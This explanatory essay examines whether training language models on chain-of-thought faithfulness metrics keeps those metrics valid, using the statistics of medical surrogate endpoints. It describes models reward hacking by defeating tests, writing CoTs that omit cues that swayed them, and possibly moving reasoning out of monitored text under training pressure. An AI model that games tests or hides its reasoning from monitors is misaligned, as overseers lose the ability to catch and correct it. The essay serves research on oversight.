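# When training on a faithfulness metric stops tracking faithfulness itself

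## Faithfulness metrics, surrogate endpoints and the problem they share

A chain of thought (CoT) is the reasoning that a language model writes out before it answers or acts. Users once had to ask for it by telling the model to think step by step. Developers now train reasoning models, which became common from late 2024, to write one by default. The text looks like an account of how the model reached its answer, and researchers have built scores to measure how accurate that account is. Some researchers now propose training models to raise those scores.

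Medicine has faced a similar problem for decades. Trials that wait for deaths or fractures take years, so researchers use surrogate endpoints, which are quicker measures, such as cholesterol or bone density, that correlate with the outcome in untreated people. Once doctors gave drugs to change them, some surrogates still predicted the outcome and others no longer did. Similarly, a faithfulness metric may or may not keep tracking faithfulness once a developer trains a model on it.

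### Why developers read the chain of thought

Part of the reason is that nearly all leading models use the Transformer design, in which information passes upward through a fixed stack of layers for each word or word fragment. A late layer's result can return to the early layers only as written text. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) conclude that any sufficiently long series of dependent steps has to pass through the chain of thought, which serves as the model's working memory. Some of the real reasoning on hard tasks must therefore appear in the text. On easier tasks, models often write out their reasoning even though they don't need to, a tendency Korbak and colleagues consider useful but not very robust.

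Developers mostly want a model's CoT to warn them of misbehavior. They give it to a monitor, a model or classifier that reads another model's CoT or actions and flags trouble. A typical target is reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the designers did not intend, such as defeating the tests instead of solving the task. Models that do this have often said so plainly in their CoT. In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers prompted GPT-4o to look for reward hacking in the coding work of a more advanced model. GPT-4o did much better with the CoT than with the actions and outputs alone. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) extended the comparison to 24 test environments and found the same advantage in almost all of them.

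*Faithfulness* is the degree to which the CoT reflects what actually produced the model's answer. *Monitorability* is how well an observer who reads the CoT can predict or detect a given property of the model's behavior. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a model that does long multiplication and leaves the step 2×2=4 out of its CoT. The CoT is not fully faithful, since it omits part of the computation, but a monitor that can fill in 2×2=4 can follow it easily. A CoT could also be faithful but not monitorable, if it recorded every step in a private shorthand that no monitor can read.

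Guan and colleagues at OpenAI care about faithfulness only as far as it affects monitorability, and they consider faithfulness by itself "operationally hard or impossible to measure." Everyone who works on faithfulness has to use a *faithfulness metric*, a computable score used in its place.

### How researchers score it

The oldest approach still in wide use is the cue test. A tester adds a cue to the prompt, such as a suggested answer, and looks for cases where the model switches to the answer it suggests. The score is the share of those cases in which the CoT mentions the cue. Suppose a model answers C to a medical question, then answers A once the prompt adds that a Stanford professor favors A. The CoT passes if it mentions the professor and fails if it argues for A on medical grounds alone. Anthropic ran this test with several kinds of cue on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model from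 early 2025, and the CoT mentioned the cue 25% of the time. The test provides no information when a model ignores the cue, and the score depends on who decides what counts as a mention.

Corruption tests leave the prompt alone and damage the CoT. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, describe four versions:

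- truncate the CoT before it reaches the answer, and make the model answer early;
- insert a mistake into one step, and let the model write the rest again;
- paraphrase the first part, keeping its meaning, and let the model continue;
- replace the whole CoT with filler, such as a row of dots.

If the answer depends on the reasoning, it should change when a tester truncates the reasoning, inserts a mistake or substitutes filler, and stay the same when the tester paraphrases it. For example, a CoT might work out 12×4=48 and add 5 to get 53. If the tester changes 48 to 46, a new answer of 51 shows that the model used the altered step, while 53 suggests that it got the result some other way. Sun and colleagues measure how much the probability of the original answer falls after the corruption, instead of only recording whether the answer changes, so a fall from 0.9 to 0.3 scores 0.6.

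A cue test and a corruption test can give conflicting results for the same CoT without either being wrong. *Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that the cue test checks whether the CoT discloses what influenced the answer, while the corruption test checks whether the answer depends on the text. A model can rely on every line it wrote and still omit the cue that influenced its answer.

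Counterfactual simulation tests whether a reader who has seen the CoT can predict what the model will do when the question changes, because a good explanation of one decision should help someone predict the next. Suppose a CoT recommends a loan because the applicant earns more than $50,000. The reader predicts a refusal at $40,000, and the tester runs that case to check. Hase and Potts turned this idea into a training method in 2026, though Fu and colleagues point out that it covers only multiple-choice tasks with two options.

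A tester can also intervene on the model itself. Tutek and colleagues introduced an unlearning test in 2025 that splits the CoT into steps and, for each step in turn, alters the model's weights to remove the knowledge that step draws on. The tester then asks the question again. Suppose a CoT states that copper conducts electricity and picks the copper wire. If the model picks the rubber band once that fact is removed from its weights, its earlier answer depended at least partly on the fact. The original version of the test counts the whole CoT as faithful if unlearning any one step changes the answer. Sun and colleagues added a graded version that measures the share of steps that change it, so two steps out of five score 0.4. The test gets closer to the model's internals than the others do, but it can only probe knowledge that the CoT states, so it misses any influence the CoT never mentions.

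Monitor scores come from a second model that reads the CoT. In the simplest form, that model grades the text. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) provides a prompt that any capable language model can use to rate *legibility* (whether a reader can follow the text) and *coverage* (whether the text contains the reasoning needed for the answer). In a more demanding form, the monitor gives a verdict, which is checked against something the tester already knows. For example, a tester can give a model a coding task that has no honest solution, so that any pass must be a hack. The monitor reads the CoT and decides whether the model hacked, and the score reflects how often the monitor is right.

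"How often it is right" needs some care. *Recall* is the share of real cases that the monitor flags, and *specificity* is the share of innocent cases that it leaves alone. A monitor can get perfect recall by flagging everything, so researchers combine the two:

G-mean = √(recall × specificity)

Suppose a monitor reads 100 CoTs from hacked solutions and 100 from honest ones, and flags 80 of the hacked ones and 10 of the honest ones. Its recall is 0.80 and its specificity is 0.90. Their product is 0.72, and the G-mean, the square root of that product, is about 0.85. A monitor that flags all 200 has a recall of 1, a specificity of 0 and a G-mean of 0. Papers often report the product itself as g-mean², as *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) does, so the same monitor can score 0.72 in one paper and 0.85 in another.

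Even recall is hard to measure when the monitor's job is to detect the influence of a cue. Some of the answers that match the cue would have matched it anyway, so their CoTs have no influence to report. If the cue raises the rate of matching answers from 20% to 50%, it caused at least 30 of every 50 matching answers, or 60%. If the monitor flags 45% of all matching answers, the usual correction divides 0.45 by 0.60 to give a recall of 0.75.

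Fu and colleagues proved that this corrected figure is an upper bound. It is correct only if every flag landed on an answer that the cue had caused. If as many flags as possible landed on answers the cue had not caused, recall is (0.45 + 0.60 − 1) / 0.60, or about 0.08. The same data are therefore consistent with a monitor that catches three quarters of the cases and with one that catches almost none. Training can also move the two bounds in opposite directions. In one of Fu and colleagues' experiments, a score built on the upper bound rose by 12.45 points while the score built on the lower bound fell by 6.22.

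These methods seem to differ in what they measure, not just in how noisy they are. Sun and colleagues cite earlier work in which tests that alter the text and tests that alter the weights led to different conclusions about the same CoTs.

### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

In a randomized trial, researchers assign some patients to a *treatment*, such as a drug or an operation, and the rest to a comparison, such as a placebo. They want to know the treatment's effect on the *true outcome*, the thing that matters to patients. *A framework for the definition and interpretation of the use of surrogate* (Ciani, Manyara and colleagues) calls this the target outcome and defines it by how patients "feel, function, or survive". A *surrogate endpoint* is a measurement that a trial uses in place of the true outcome, such as blood pressure, tumor shrinkage or the level of HDL ("good") cholesterol. The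 same paper quotes estimates that between 20 and 80 percent of published trials have a surrogate as their main result, depending on how one defines the term.

To meet the definition, a surrogate has to stand in for the effect of the treatment on the true outcome, not just correlate with that outcome. For example, people with more amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease, may well be more likely to have dementia, but it doesn't follow that removing amyloid slows the dementia. The US Food and Drug Administration gave accelerated approval to two drugs, aducanumab and lecanemab, on evidence that they cleared amyloid. The findings on patients' cognition were mixed, and the approvals reopened an old argument about surrogates.

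Some outcomes are hard to classify as surrogate or true. A score on a test of memory and daily function measures changes that patients and families can notice, so it looks like a true outcome. But it also stands in for later outcomes, such as the need for institutional care. Ciani and colleagues asked clinicians, regulators, patients and others to classify such intermediate outcomes, and the respondents did not reach a consensus.

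### Training as treatment

The correspondence between the two fields is fairly direct:

| In a clinical trial | In model training |
|---|---|
| Surrogate endpoint | Faithfulness metric |
| Treatment | Training on the metric |
| True outcome | Faithfulness |
| Patient | A single CoT |
| Trial | A training run |

"Training on the metric" means any use of it as a training target, whether it enters the reward (which training raises) or the loss (which training lowers), or selects the examples that the model learns from. Monitorability has roughly the same place in the table as the memory test in Alzheimer's research. It is a stand-in for faithfulness when the goal is to know how a model reasons. But for a developer who wants to catch reward hacking, the true outcome is detected misbehavior, and faithfulness matters only as a means to it.

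The table also shows what evidence is missing when someone validates a metric on a finished model. Scores on existing CoTs are like measurements on untreated patients. Sun and colleagues make this point about faithfulness metrics, arguing that comparing them on fixed CoTs cannot show what each metric rewards once a model optimizes for it.

The analogy with drugs has two main limits, and both make the problem harder for models. The first is that training changes the model at every update, while a drug stays the same molecule throughout its trial. Its makers may have chosen it partly because it moves a biomarker, but they don't alter it during the trial to move the biomarker further. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model tries many responses and training reinforces those that earn reward. OpenAI describes this as in effect a search for the CoTs most useful for reaching a high-reward answer.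 If a developer adds a faithfulness metric to the reward, the search extends to CoTs that score well on the metric, and it favors whatever raises the score most easily. On a cue test, that might be a stock sentence that mentions every hint in the prompt, including hints that didn't affect the answer.

The other limit of the comparison is that faithfulness has no direct measure. A long enough clinical trial will expose a bad surrogate because researchers can count deaths, but they can't count faithful CoTs in the same way.

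Explanation scores had this kind of problem before reasoning models arrived. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) studied ten systems from a public question-answering leaderboard, where each system had to name the sentences that supported its answer. The leaderboard scored those sentences by their overlap with the ones human annotators had picked. The scores correlated poorly with people's ratings of the explanations, and they became less informative the more developers used them. Schuff and colleagues attributed the decline to Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. They studied how good explanations seem to users and assumed the explanations were faithful, so the result applies to faithfulness metrics only by analogy. The competition was also slow, with human teams submitting one system at a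 time.

### Why the question is open in late 2026

Some developers try not to reward or punish what a chain of thought (CoT) contains. Guan and colleagues state that OpenAI aims to avoid strong optimization pressure on it. Training the text directly may make it a less faithful record of how the model decides, a concern that Korbak and colleagues spelled out in 2025. Following such a policy takes some effort. Anthropic has broken it by accident more than once, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*.

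Leaving the CoT alone may not be enough to keep it useful, however. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not materially harm monitorability. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) is more pessimistic. It tracks how well models reason without a CoT and how well they can control what their CoT contains. Better base models and some architecture changes raise the first ability, while reinforcement learning and model-generated training data can raise the second. OpenAI acknowledges that both measures are imperfect proxies but expects models to become harder to monitor as they scale.

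If they are right, a hands-off policy protects something that is declining for other reasons, and the case for deliberately training CoTs is stronger. Fu and colleagues published three ways of doing so in October 2026. In the same month, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues proposed in *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) adding a separate training stage for monitorability to the current practice of shielding the CoT from direct pressure.

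## The conditions a surrogate must meet to stay valid under treatment

A measurement can track the true outcome closely in untreated patients and still mispredict a drug's effect on that outcome. Since the 1980s, statisticians have tried to specify what else must be true for the measurement to serve as a surrogate for the outcome. Their conditions use Z for the treatment (1 for treated, 0 for the comparison), S for the surrogate and T for the true outcome. When a developer trains a model on a faithfulness metric, Z is whether the model has had that training, S is whether a CoT passes the metric, and T is whether the CoT is faithful.

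### Prentice's definition and criteria

In the 1980s many researchers accepted a surrogate, S, if it correlated well enough with the true endpoint, T. *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Prentice, 1989) set a stricter standard. Under its definition, S is a surrogate for T only if a test of the null hypothesis that the treatment has no effect on S is also a valid test of the null hypothesis that it has no effect on T. Roughly, a treatment must change S if and only if it changes T.

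The definition covers only the treatments being compared. Blood pressure may be a good surrogate for heart disease when a trial compares two drugs that lower blood pressure. It is unlikely to work for drugs that lower cholesterol, because they can prevent heart disease without lowering blood pressure. Likewise, a metric that works for filtering training data may not work as a reward in reinforcement learning.

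To make the definition testable, Prentice derived conditions that imply it. He wrote them for rates of failure over time, but for a yes-or-no outcome they come down to two lines:

1. P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)
2. P(T | S) ≠ P(T)

The first line is harder to satisfy, and it means that T is independent of Z given S. Once you know a patient's blood pressure, also knowing whether they took the drug doesn't help you predict their risk of death. The second line means that S carries some information about T. Prentice also had to exclude treatments that shift S in ways that cancel out and leave the average risk unchanged.

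Condition 1 works because of how the overall rate of T breaks down:

P(T | Z) = Σ P(T | S = s) × P(S = s | Z), summed over the values s of the surrogate

Z appears only in the last term. If the treatment leaves the distribution of S alone, nothing else on the right can change, so T can't change either. When S is pass or fail, the same equation gives the size and direction of the effect:

change in T = change in pass rate × (rate of T among passes − rate of T among fails)

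Later authors often list four criteria instead of two. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* (Bujkiewicz, Thompson and colleagues, 2015) gives the usual version: the treatment significantly affects S, the treatment significantly affects T, S significantly affects T, and S fully mediates the treatment's effect on T. The first two criteria are the additions, and they awkwardly prevent a trial in which the treatment did nothing to T from counting toward validating S.

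Prentice's main example shows how hard condition 1 is to meet. Researchers wanted to judge breast cancer screening by how many women later received a diagnosis of "advanced" cancer, without waiting for deaths. Condition 1 requires the death rate from breast cancer to be the same with and without screening, both among women who don't receive that diagnosis and among women who do. For the first group, the "advanced" category has to be wide enough to include nearly every dangerous tumor. That conflicts with what the second group requires, a category narrow enough that earlier detection makes no further difference.

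Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about surrogates. He cited the Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial, in which the treated group had clearly better blood pressure, smoking habits and cholesterol than the controls, but not the expected drop in deaths from heart disease. He suggested that risk built up over decades may take years to fall, and may never fall completely. If so, two people with the same cholesterol level today can have different risks because one of them reached it through treatment.

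### A worked example with one hundred CoTs

This invented example applies the conditions to a faithfulness metric. A developer takes 100 fixed prompts and looks at the CoT the model writes for each one before and after training on the metric. "The same CoT" means the CoT for the same prompt.

| CoTs | Number | Faithful before training | Faithful after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the metric before and after | 40 | 40 | 40 |
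| Fail before, pass after | 40 | 12 | 4 |
| Fail before and after | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 100 | 52 | 44 |

The pass rate doubles from 40% to 80%, while faithfulness falls from 52% to 44%. Condition 2 still holds, because passing CoTs are much more likely to be faithful than failing ones both before and after training. Before training, all 40 passing CoTs are faithful, compared with 12 of the 60 that fail (20%). After training, 44 of the 80 passing CoTs are faithful (55%), compared with none of the 20 that fail.

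Condition 1 requires passing CoTs to be faithful equally often with and without training, and requires the same of failing CoTs. It fails on both counts because training lowers the rate from 100% to 55% for passing CoTs and from 20% to 0% for failing ones.

The developer can't see this without measuring faithfulness after training. Suppose they checked the metric carefully beforehand, as people usually do, and then recorded only the pass rate. In the earlier check, passing CoTs were always faithful and failing ones were faithful 20% of the time, and 80% of CoTs now pass. If those faithfulness rates still held, overall faithfulness would be 0.80 × 100% + 0.20 × 20% = 84%. But the records would be the same whether training had raised faithfulness to 84% or lowered it to 44%.

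A few measurements would be enough to tell the two apart. If the developer picked five of the 80 passing CoTs at random, at least one would be unfaithful about 95% of the time. The difficulty is judging whether each one is faithful.

The example also shows that Prentice's definition covers only whether there is an effect, while a developer also wants to know its direction. A test on the pass rate would be right to reject the hypothesis of no effect, even though training lowered faithfulness.

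### How shared causes distort the test

When a trial has measured both S and T, researchers can test Condition 1 by comparing treated and untreated patients who have the same S. But this comparison can mislead in either direction if an unmeasured factor, such as good general health, improves both S and T in some patients.

In a hypothetical example, two drugs each go through a trial with 100 treated patients and 100 similar patients on placebo. In each group, 40 patients would have normal blood pressure with or without the drug, 40 would have it only with the drug, and 20 would have high blood pressure either way.

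| | Drug A: survivors without → with the drug | Drug B: survivors without → with the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Normal either way (40) | 36 → 36 | 24 → 32 |
| Normal only with the drug (40) | 16 → 24 | 8 → 16 |
| High either way (20) | 4 → 4 | 4 → 4 |
| Survival among patients with normal blood pressure | 90% → 75% | 60% → 60% |
| Survival among patients with high blood pressure | 33% → 20% | 20% → 20% |

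Drug A saves eight patients, and it lowered the blood pressure of all eight. Blood pressure is a nearly ideal surrogate for this drug, but condition 1 fails badly. Without the drug, the patients with normal blood pressure are the 40 healthiest. With the drug, 40 less healthy patients join them and lower the group's survival rate to 75%, although no one is worse off.

Drug B passes the test exactly. But half of the 16 patients it saves had normal blood pressure anyway, so the drug must have helped them in some way that doesn't show up in blood pressure. That extra benefit happens to offset the arrival of sicker patients in the group. A new version of drug B without that extra benefit would lower blood pressure just as much but save half as many people.

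Randomization doesn't prevent this. It makes the treated and untreated groups alike at the start, but *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) points out that researchers measure S after randomization. Once they sort patients by S, they are comparing different kinds of people. *Evaluating Causal Effect Predictiveness of Candidate Surrogate Endpoints* (Gilbert and Hudgens) calls the result a "net effect", which mixes the treatment's effect with differences between the people in each group.

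The 100 CoTs contain the same mixture. If training had made 40 more CoTs pass without changing the faithfulness of any CoT, 52 of the 80 passing CoTs would be faithful, or 65%. So 35 points of the fall from 100% to 55% come from the change in which CoTs pass, and only 10 from CoTs becoming less faithful. A developer who sees the faithfulness of passing CoTs drop after training can conclude that the old reading of the metric no longer applies, but not yet that training did any harm.

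A partial remedy is to measure the shared causes and compare cases in which they are the same. *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments* (Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues, 2026) states Prentice's condition in this form, with T independent of Z given S and a set X of facts recorded before treatment. For CoTs, X might include the difficulty of the question. The condition still fails if the treatment affects T directly, or through something unmeasured for which S is only a proxy. Margueritte and colleagues consider the condition more plausible for several relevant measurements together than for any single one.

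The test also has a statistical weakness. Passing it means finding no difference between treated and untreated patients with the same S, and a small trial will often find no difference even when one exists. MacCormick, Czanner and Faragher (2015) conclude in *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* that Prentice's criteria can rule out a poor surrogate but can never validate a good one.

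### The proportion of the effect that the surrogate explains

Few surrogates capture all of a treatment's effect, so in 1992 Freedman and colleagues proposed measuring how much of it they capture. Their *proportion explained* compares two estimates of the effect on T:

PE = 1 − β_S / β

Here β is the treatment's effect on T, and β_S is the effect after adjusting for S, that is, among patients with the same S. If a drug raises survival by 10 points overall but by only 2 points among patients with the same blood pressure, blood pressure explains 1 − 2/10, or 80%, of the effect. A surrogate that meets condition 1 has β_S = 0, so it explains 100% of the effect.

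The name is misleading because PE can be negative or exceed 100%. If adjusting for S turns a benefit of 10 points into a harm of 2, PE is 120%. In the example of the 100 CoTs, training lowers faithfulness by 8 points overall, and a standard linear regression estimates a drop of 36 points among CoTs with the same result on the metric. PE is then 1 − 36/8, or −350%.

Shared causes also distort PE, because it relies on the same comparison as Prentice's test. The same kind of regression gives a PE of 280% for drug A, although one might expect 100% because all of the drug's benefit went to patients whose blood pressure it changed. For drug B, PE is 100%, although one might expect 50%.

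It is also hard to estimate. According to MacCormick and colleagues, its confidence interval is wide unless the effect on T is more than about four times its standard error. To estimate an 8-point drop in faithfulness that precisely from separate samples, a developer would have to judge about 1,240 CoTs from each model. The estimate also becomes unstable when the treatment moves S very strongly, as a good treatment should. If training raised the pass rate to 99%, the comparison among failing CoTs would depend on only 1% of the trained model's CoTs.

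Buyse and Molenberghs (1998), in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, replaced PE with two numbers. The *relative effect* is the treatment's effect on T divided by its effect on S. The *adjusted association* is the association between S and T across individual patients after adjusting for treatment. For yes-or-no outcomes it is an odds ratio, which would be infinite for a perfect association.

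The 100 CoTs get that perfect score, an infinite odds ratio, both before training, when no passing CoT is unfaithful, and after training, when no failing CoT is faithful. Yet the relative effect is −8/40, or −0.2. An excellent individual-level association can therefore accompany a treatment effect in the wrong direction. Because the relative effect from one trial can't show whether the next treatment will behave the same way, researchers compare effects across many trials.

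### Sorting patients by how the treatment would change them

The table for drugs A and B grouped patients by what their blood pressure would be with and without the drug. In 2002 Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin generalized this idea as *principal stratification*. Each patient has two potential values of the surrogate, S(1) if treated and S(0) if not, and two potential outcomes, T(1) and T(0). Patients with the same pair S(1), S(0) form a stratum. The treatment can't move anyone between strata, because the pair covers both possibilities. Any difference between T(1) and T(0) within a stratum is therefore an effect of the treatment.

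Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, divide the field into two approaches. The first, which includes Prentice's criteria, combines the treatment's effect on S with the effect of S on T. The second, which includes principal stratification, is concerned only with whether the treatment's effect on S predicts its effect on T. The second seems a better fit for faithfulness metrics. A cue test doesn't make a CoT faithful, so it makes little sense to ask how much of the treatment's effect on faithfulness passes through the test score.

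Gilbert and Hudgens set two requirements for a surrogate in these terms. With T = 1 as the good outcome, they are:

- *Average causal necessity*: P(T(1) = 1) = P(T(0) = 1) in every stratum where S(1) = S(0). On average, the treatment doesn't change the outcome of patients whose surrogate it doesn't change.
- *Average causal sufficiency*: P(T(1) = 1) ≠ P(T(0) = 1) in every stratum where S(1) and S(0) differ by more than some constant C. A large enough change in the surrogate always comes with some change in the outcome.

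Drug A meets both conditions. Drug B fails the first, because it saves eight patients whose blood pressure was normal anyway. The method therefore gives a sensible result for both drugs, while Prentice's test gave the wrong one.

In the CoT example, training changes neither the metric nor faithfulness for 60 CoTs, so the metric meets causal necessity. Among the 40 that start to pass, faithfulness drops from 30% to 10%. Sufficiency as written requires only a difference, so the metric meets that too and is a valid surrogate by this definition. A summary score that Gilbert and Hudgens propose also ignores the direction of the effect. It takes the size of the average effect on T among units whose surrogate improved, and divides it by the sum of that size and the size of the average effect among units whose surrogate stayed the same. Scores above 0.5 suggest some value as a surrogate. Here the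 two sizes are 20 points and 0, so the score is 20/(20 + 0) = 1, the highest possible.

A rise in this metric does predict a change in faithfulness, but the change is a fall. Gilbert and Hudgens also give a one-sided version of sufficiency for trials where higher S is supposed to be better. It requires T to improve wherever S rises by more than C. Developers need this one-sided version, and the metric fails it.

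The method's drawback is that nobody can observe the strata. Each patient gets either the drug or the placebo, so researchers see S(1) or S(0) but never both. According to Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*, even a randomized trial can't show how the two sets of potential values are related.

Researchers have found ways around this in special cases. In trials of HIV vaccines, people on placebo have almost no immune response to the virus, so S(0) is nearly the same for everyone. Researchers still need to estimate how strongly each person on placebo would have responded to the vaccine. Gilbert and Hudgens do this using a measurement taken before the trial that predicts the response. They assume that the measurement does not help predict infection once the response is known. Liu and colleagues,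 instead of choosing one assumption, consider a range of ways in which the potential values could be related and judge the surrogate by the worst case. If the data are compatible with the surrogate and the outcome moving in opposite directions, their estimate of the surrogate's value shrinks toward zero.

Developers have an advantage here because they can observe both S(0) and S(1) by keeping a copy of the model from before training and running both versions on the same prompts. Models usually sample their text at random, so the same version may pass on one attempt and fail on the next, and a careful developer would compare pass rates over repeated attempts. Developers would still need to measure T for both versions.

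### The surrogate paradox

A *surrogate paradox* occurs when treatment improves a surrogate that is associated with better outcomes, yet makes the outcomes worse. The 100 CoTs are an example. Chen and colleagues named the paradox in 2007 in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, which shows that it can occur even with surrogates that meet the earlier formal definitions.

Prentice's conditions rule out the paradox when a surrogate is either pass or fail, but not when it is a graded score. As the equation for the change in T shows, if a pass means the same thing with and without treatment, and passes do better than fails, then more passes must mean better outcomes on average. But suppose a metric gives each CoT 0, 1 or 2 points, and that CoTs with those scores are faithful 10%, 60% and 65% of the time, both before and after training. Before training every CoT scores 1, so 60% are faithful. Afterwards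 40% score 0 and 60% score 2. The average score has risen from 1 to 1.2, while faithfulness has fallen to 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 65% = 43%. Condition 1 holds exactly and higher scores are better at every step, but moving from 1 to 2 raises the chance that a CoT is faithful by only 5 percentage points, while moving from 1 to 0 lowers it by 50. Developers who track only a metric's average could easily miss the fall in faithfulness.

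The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele described three ways in which the paradox can arise.

**A direct effect of treatment.** The treatment may harm T by a path that doesn't involve S. The best-known case is a group of drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats but raised the death rate. Whether S still predicts T depends on how the harm relates to the treatment's effect on S. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, a 2022 explainer on cancer trials, considers a treatment that shrinks tumors but carries a long-term risk of lethal toxicity. Better results on the surrogate can still predict better survival if the risk is unrelated to how well the drug works on the tumor, but they may predict nothing if the risk grows with the benefit. A training method could produce the second case if stronger pressure on the text both raised the score and taught the model to do more of its reasoning outside the text.

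S and T may correlate only because they share a cause (**confounding**). For example, models may write out every step and also follow those steps when a question is easy, so complete CoTs tend to be faithful. If a developer then trains the model to write out every step on hard questions, it may not follow them. If the extra steps replace an honest account of a guess, faithfulness will fall, even though complete CoTs were more faithful in every earlier dataset.

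A treatment may improve the surrogate, and the surrogate may improve the true outcome, but in different patients. Suppose a model being trained on a faithfulness metric answers 40 of 100 prompts from memory, and half of those CoTs are faithful whether or not they pass the metric. The other 60 prompts need real working out, and there a CoT is faithful exactly when it passes. Before training, half of each group passes, so 20 + 30 = 50 CoTs are faithful. Training then makes all 40 of the memory questions pass, because the score is easier to raise there, and makes 10 of the harder ones stop passing. The pass rate rises from 50% to 60% while faithfulness falls from 50% to 40%. This happens even though training has no direct effect on faithfulness and nothing confounds the link between the metric and faithfulness before training.

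The paradox in the first example comes at least partly from confounding. The metric looked good before training largely because of differences between prompts: 40 always pass and are always faithful, and 20 never pass and are never faithful. The counts don't show why the 40 CoTs that started to pass became less faithful. Whatever made them pass may also have made them less faithful, or training may have reduced their faithfulness separately.

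MacCormick and colleagues report that VanderWeele also proposed three questions to ask before relying on a surrogate, one for each route. Might the treatment harm T directly? Might the link between S and T be due to confounding? Might the treatment move S in different people from those in whom S affects T? If the answer to all three is "probably not", a researcher can be more confident in the surrogate. The answers depend on background knowledge and judgment, and a surrogate that fails one condition may still work, because the conditions are jointly sufficient but not necessary. Liu and colleagues cite later conditions, from 2020, that can be tested against data and are sufficient, and almost necessary, to exclude the paradox for average effects. An average can still hide harm to individuals. In the first example, the net loss of eight faithful CoTs could mean that eight became unfaithful,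 or that twelve did and four others became faithful.

### What each criterion would require of a faithfulness metric

To apply Prentice's criteria, a developer would need one model trained on the metric and another given the same training without it. The original model is a weaker comparison, because ordinary reinforcement learning may change faithfulness too. After matching for question difficulty and any other likely shared cause, CoTs that pass the metric must be faithful equally often in both models, and the same must hold for CoTs that fail. The metric can qualify even though it reads the CoT after the reasoning has taken place. Prentice noted that a later measurement can stand in for an earlier one that is harder to make, under the same condition.

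A metric that met the criteria would meet them only for the training method it was tested on. Prentice allowed researchers to extend a surrogate to related treatments, for instance from one screening program to similar ones, if theory or evidence supports it. It is less clear that a longer training run with the same reward counts as related, because the model may find a new way to score well on the metric as training continues, while a screening program works the same way from year to year.

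The proportion explained would add little. Estimating it requires a training run with a large effect on faithfulness and well over a thousand judged CoTs, and the result is hard to interpret when training does harm, which is the case a developer most needs to detect.

Principal stratification would require running both models on the same prompts and sorting the prompts by how the score changed. Where the score stayed the same, faithfulness should too. If it doesn't, training is affecting faithfulness in ways the metric misses. Where the score rose, faithfulness should also rise. The second check is more useful, and it can take fairly little work because the developer has to judge only the CoTs that newly pass, in both their old and new versions. In the first example, that means judging 40 pairs, which account for the entire loss of faithfulness.

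However, a single run can't establish how much faithfulness changes for a given rise in the score. Margueritte and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, the treatment's effect on any variable it changes can be multiplied by a constant to match its average effect on the outcome. Multiplying the change in pass rate by −0.2 exactly reproduces the loss of faithfulness among the 100 CoTs. If training had also changed average CoT length, a suitable multiple of that change would reproduce the same loss.

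VanderWeele's questions are the only ones a developer can consider before training begins. The first is whether the model could raise its score while moving some of its reasoning out of the text. The second is whether the metric would still separate faithful from unfaithful CoTs among equally difficult questions. The third is whether the score will rise on the prompts where it is informative or on those where it is easiest to raise. For most current metrics, the answer to the first question is probably "yes", which makes the other checks hard to skip. They all depend on judging whether the trained model's CoTs are faithful, which no one can observe directly.

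## What stands in for the true outcome when faithfulness cannot be observed

A developer can record every number a model computes but still can't observe faithfulness, because nobody knows how to turn those numbers into a list of the model's reasons and compare it with the CoT. Sun and colleagues accept that no gold metric can exist without a ground truth for the underlying reasoning. Anyone validating a faithfulness metric therefore has to choose a substitute for the true outcome, which is itself a kind of surrogate.

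### Why nobody can read faithfulness off the model

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, came fairly close to trying to measure faithfulness directly. They count a reasoning step as faithful if the model's activations (its internal numbers) encode the content of the step and that encoding helps to cause the output. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the activations of a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model as it reread its own analyses of insecure code. The probes could identify which reasoning steps an analysis contained, but so could classifiers given only the text, so the probes may just have picked up what the model was reading.

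Removing the direction in the activations that a probe linked to spotting a vulnerability changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions. This is some evidence that the encoding affects the verdict, but it doesn't identify which CoTs are faithful. In a second study, a supposed expert's opinion changed the model's answers, but all seven attempts to locate that influence inside the model failed.

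Researchers also disagree about how much a faithful CoT has to include. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, point out that a model does much of its computation in parallel, so any written account must leave things out, and a CoT that fails a cue test may be incomplete rather than false. They sampled 128 CoTs per question and, from those that switched to the hinted answer, estimated the chance that at least one of 16 would mention the hint. For one small model and a professor's hint, the chance was close to 90%, which they take as a sign of incompleteness. This inference is weak, because a model that mentions the hint only 13% of the time would have an 89% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts.

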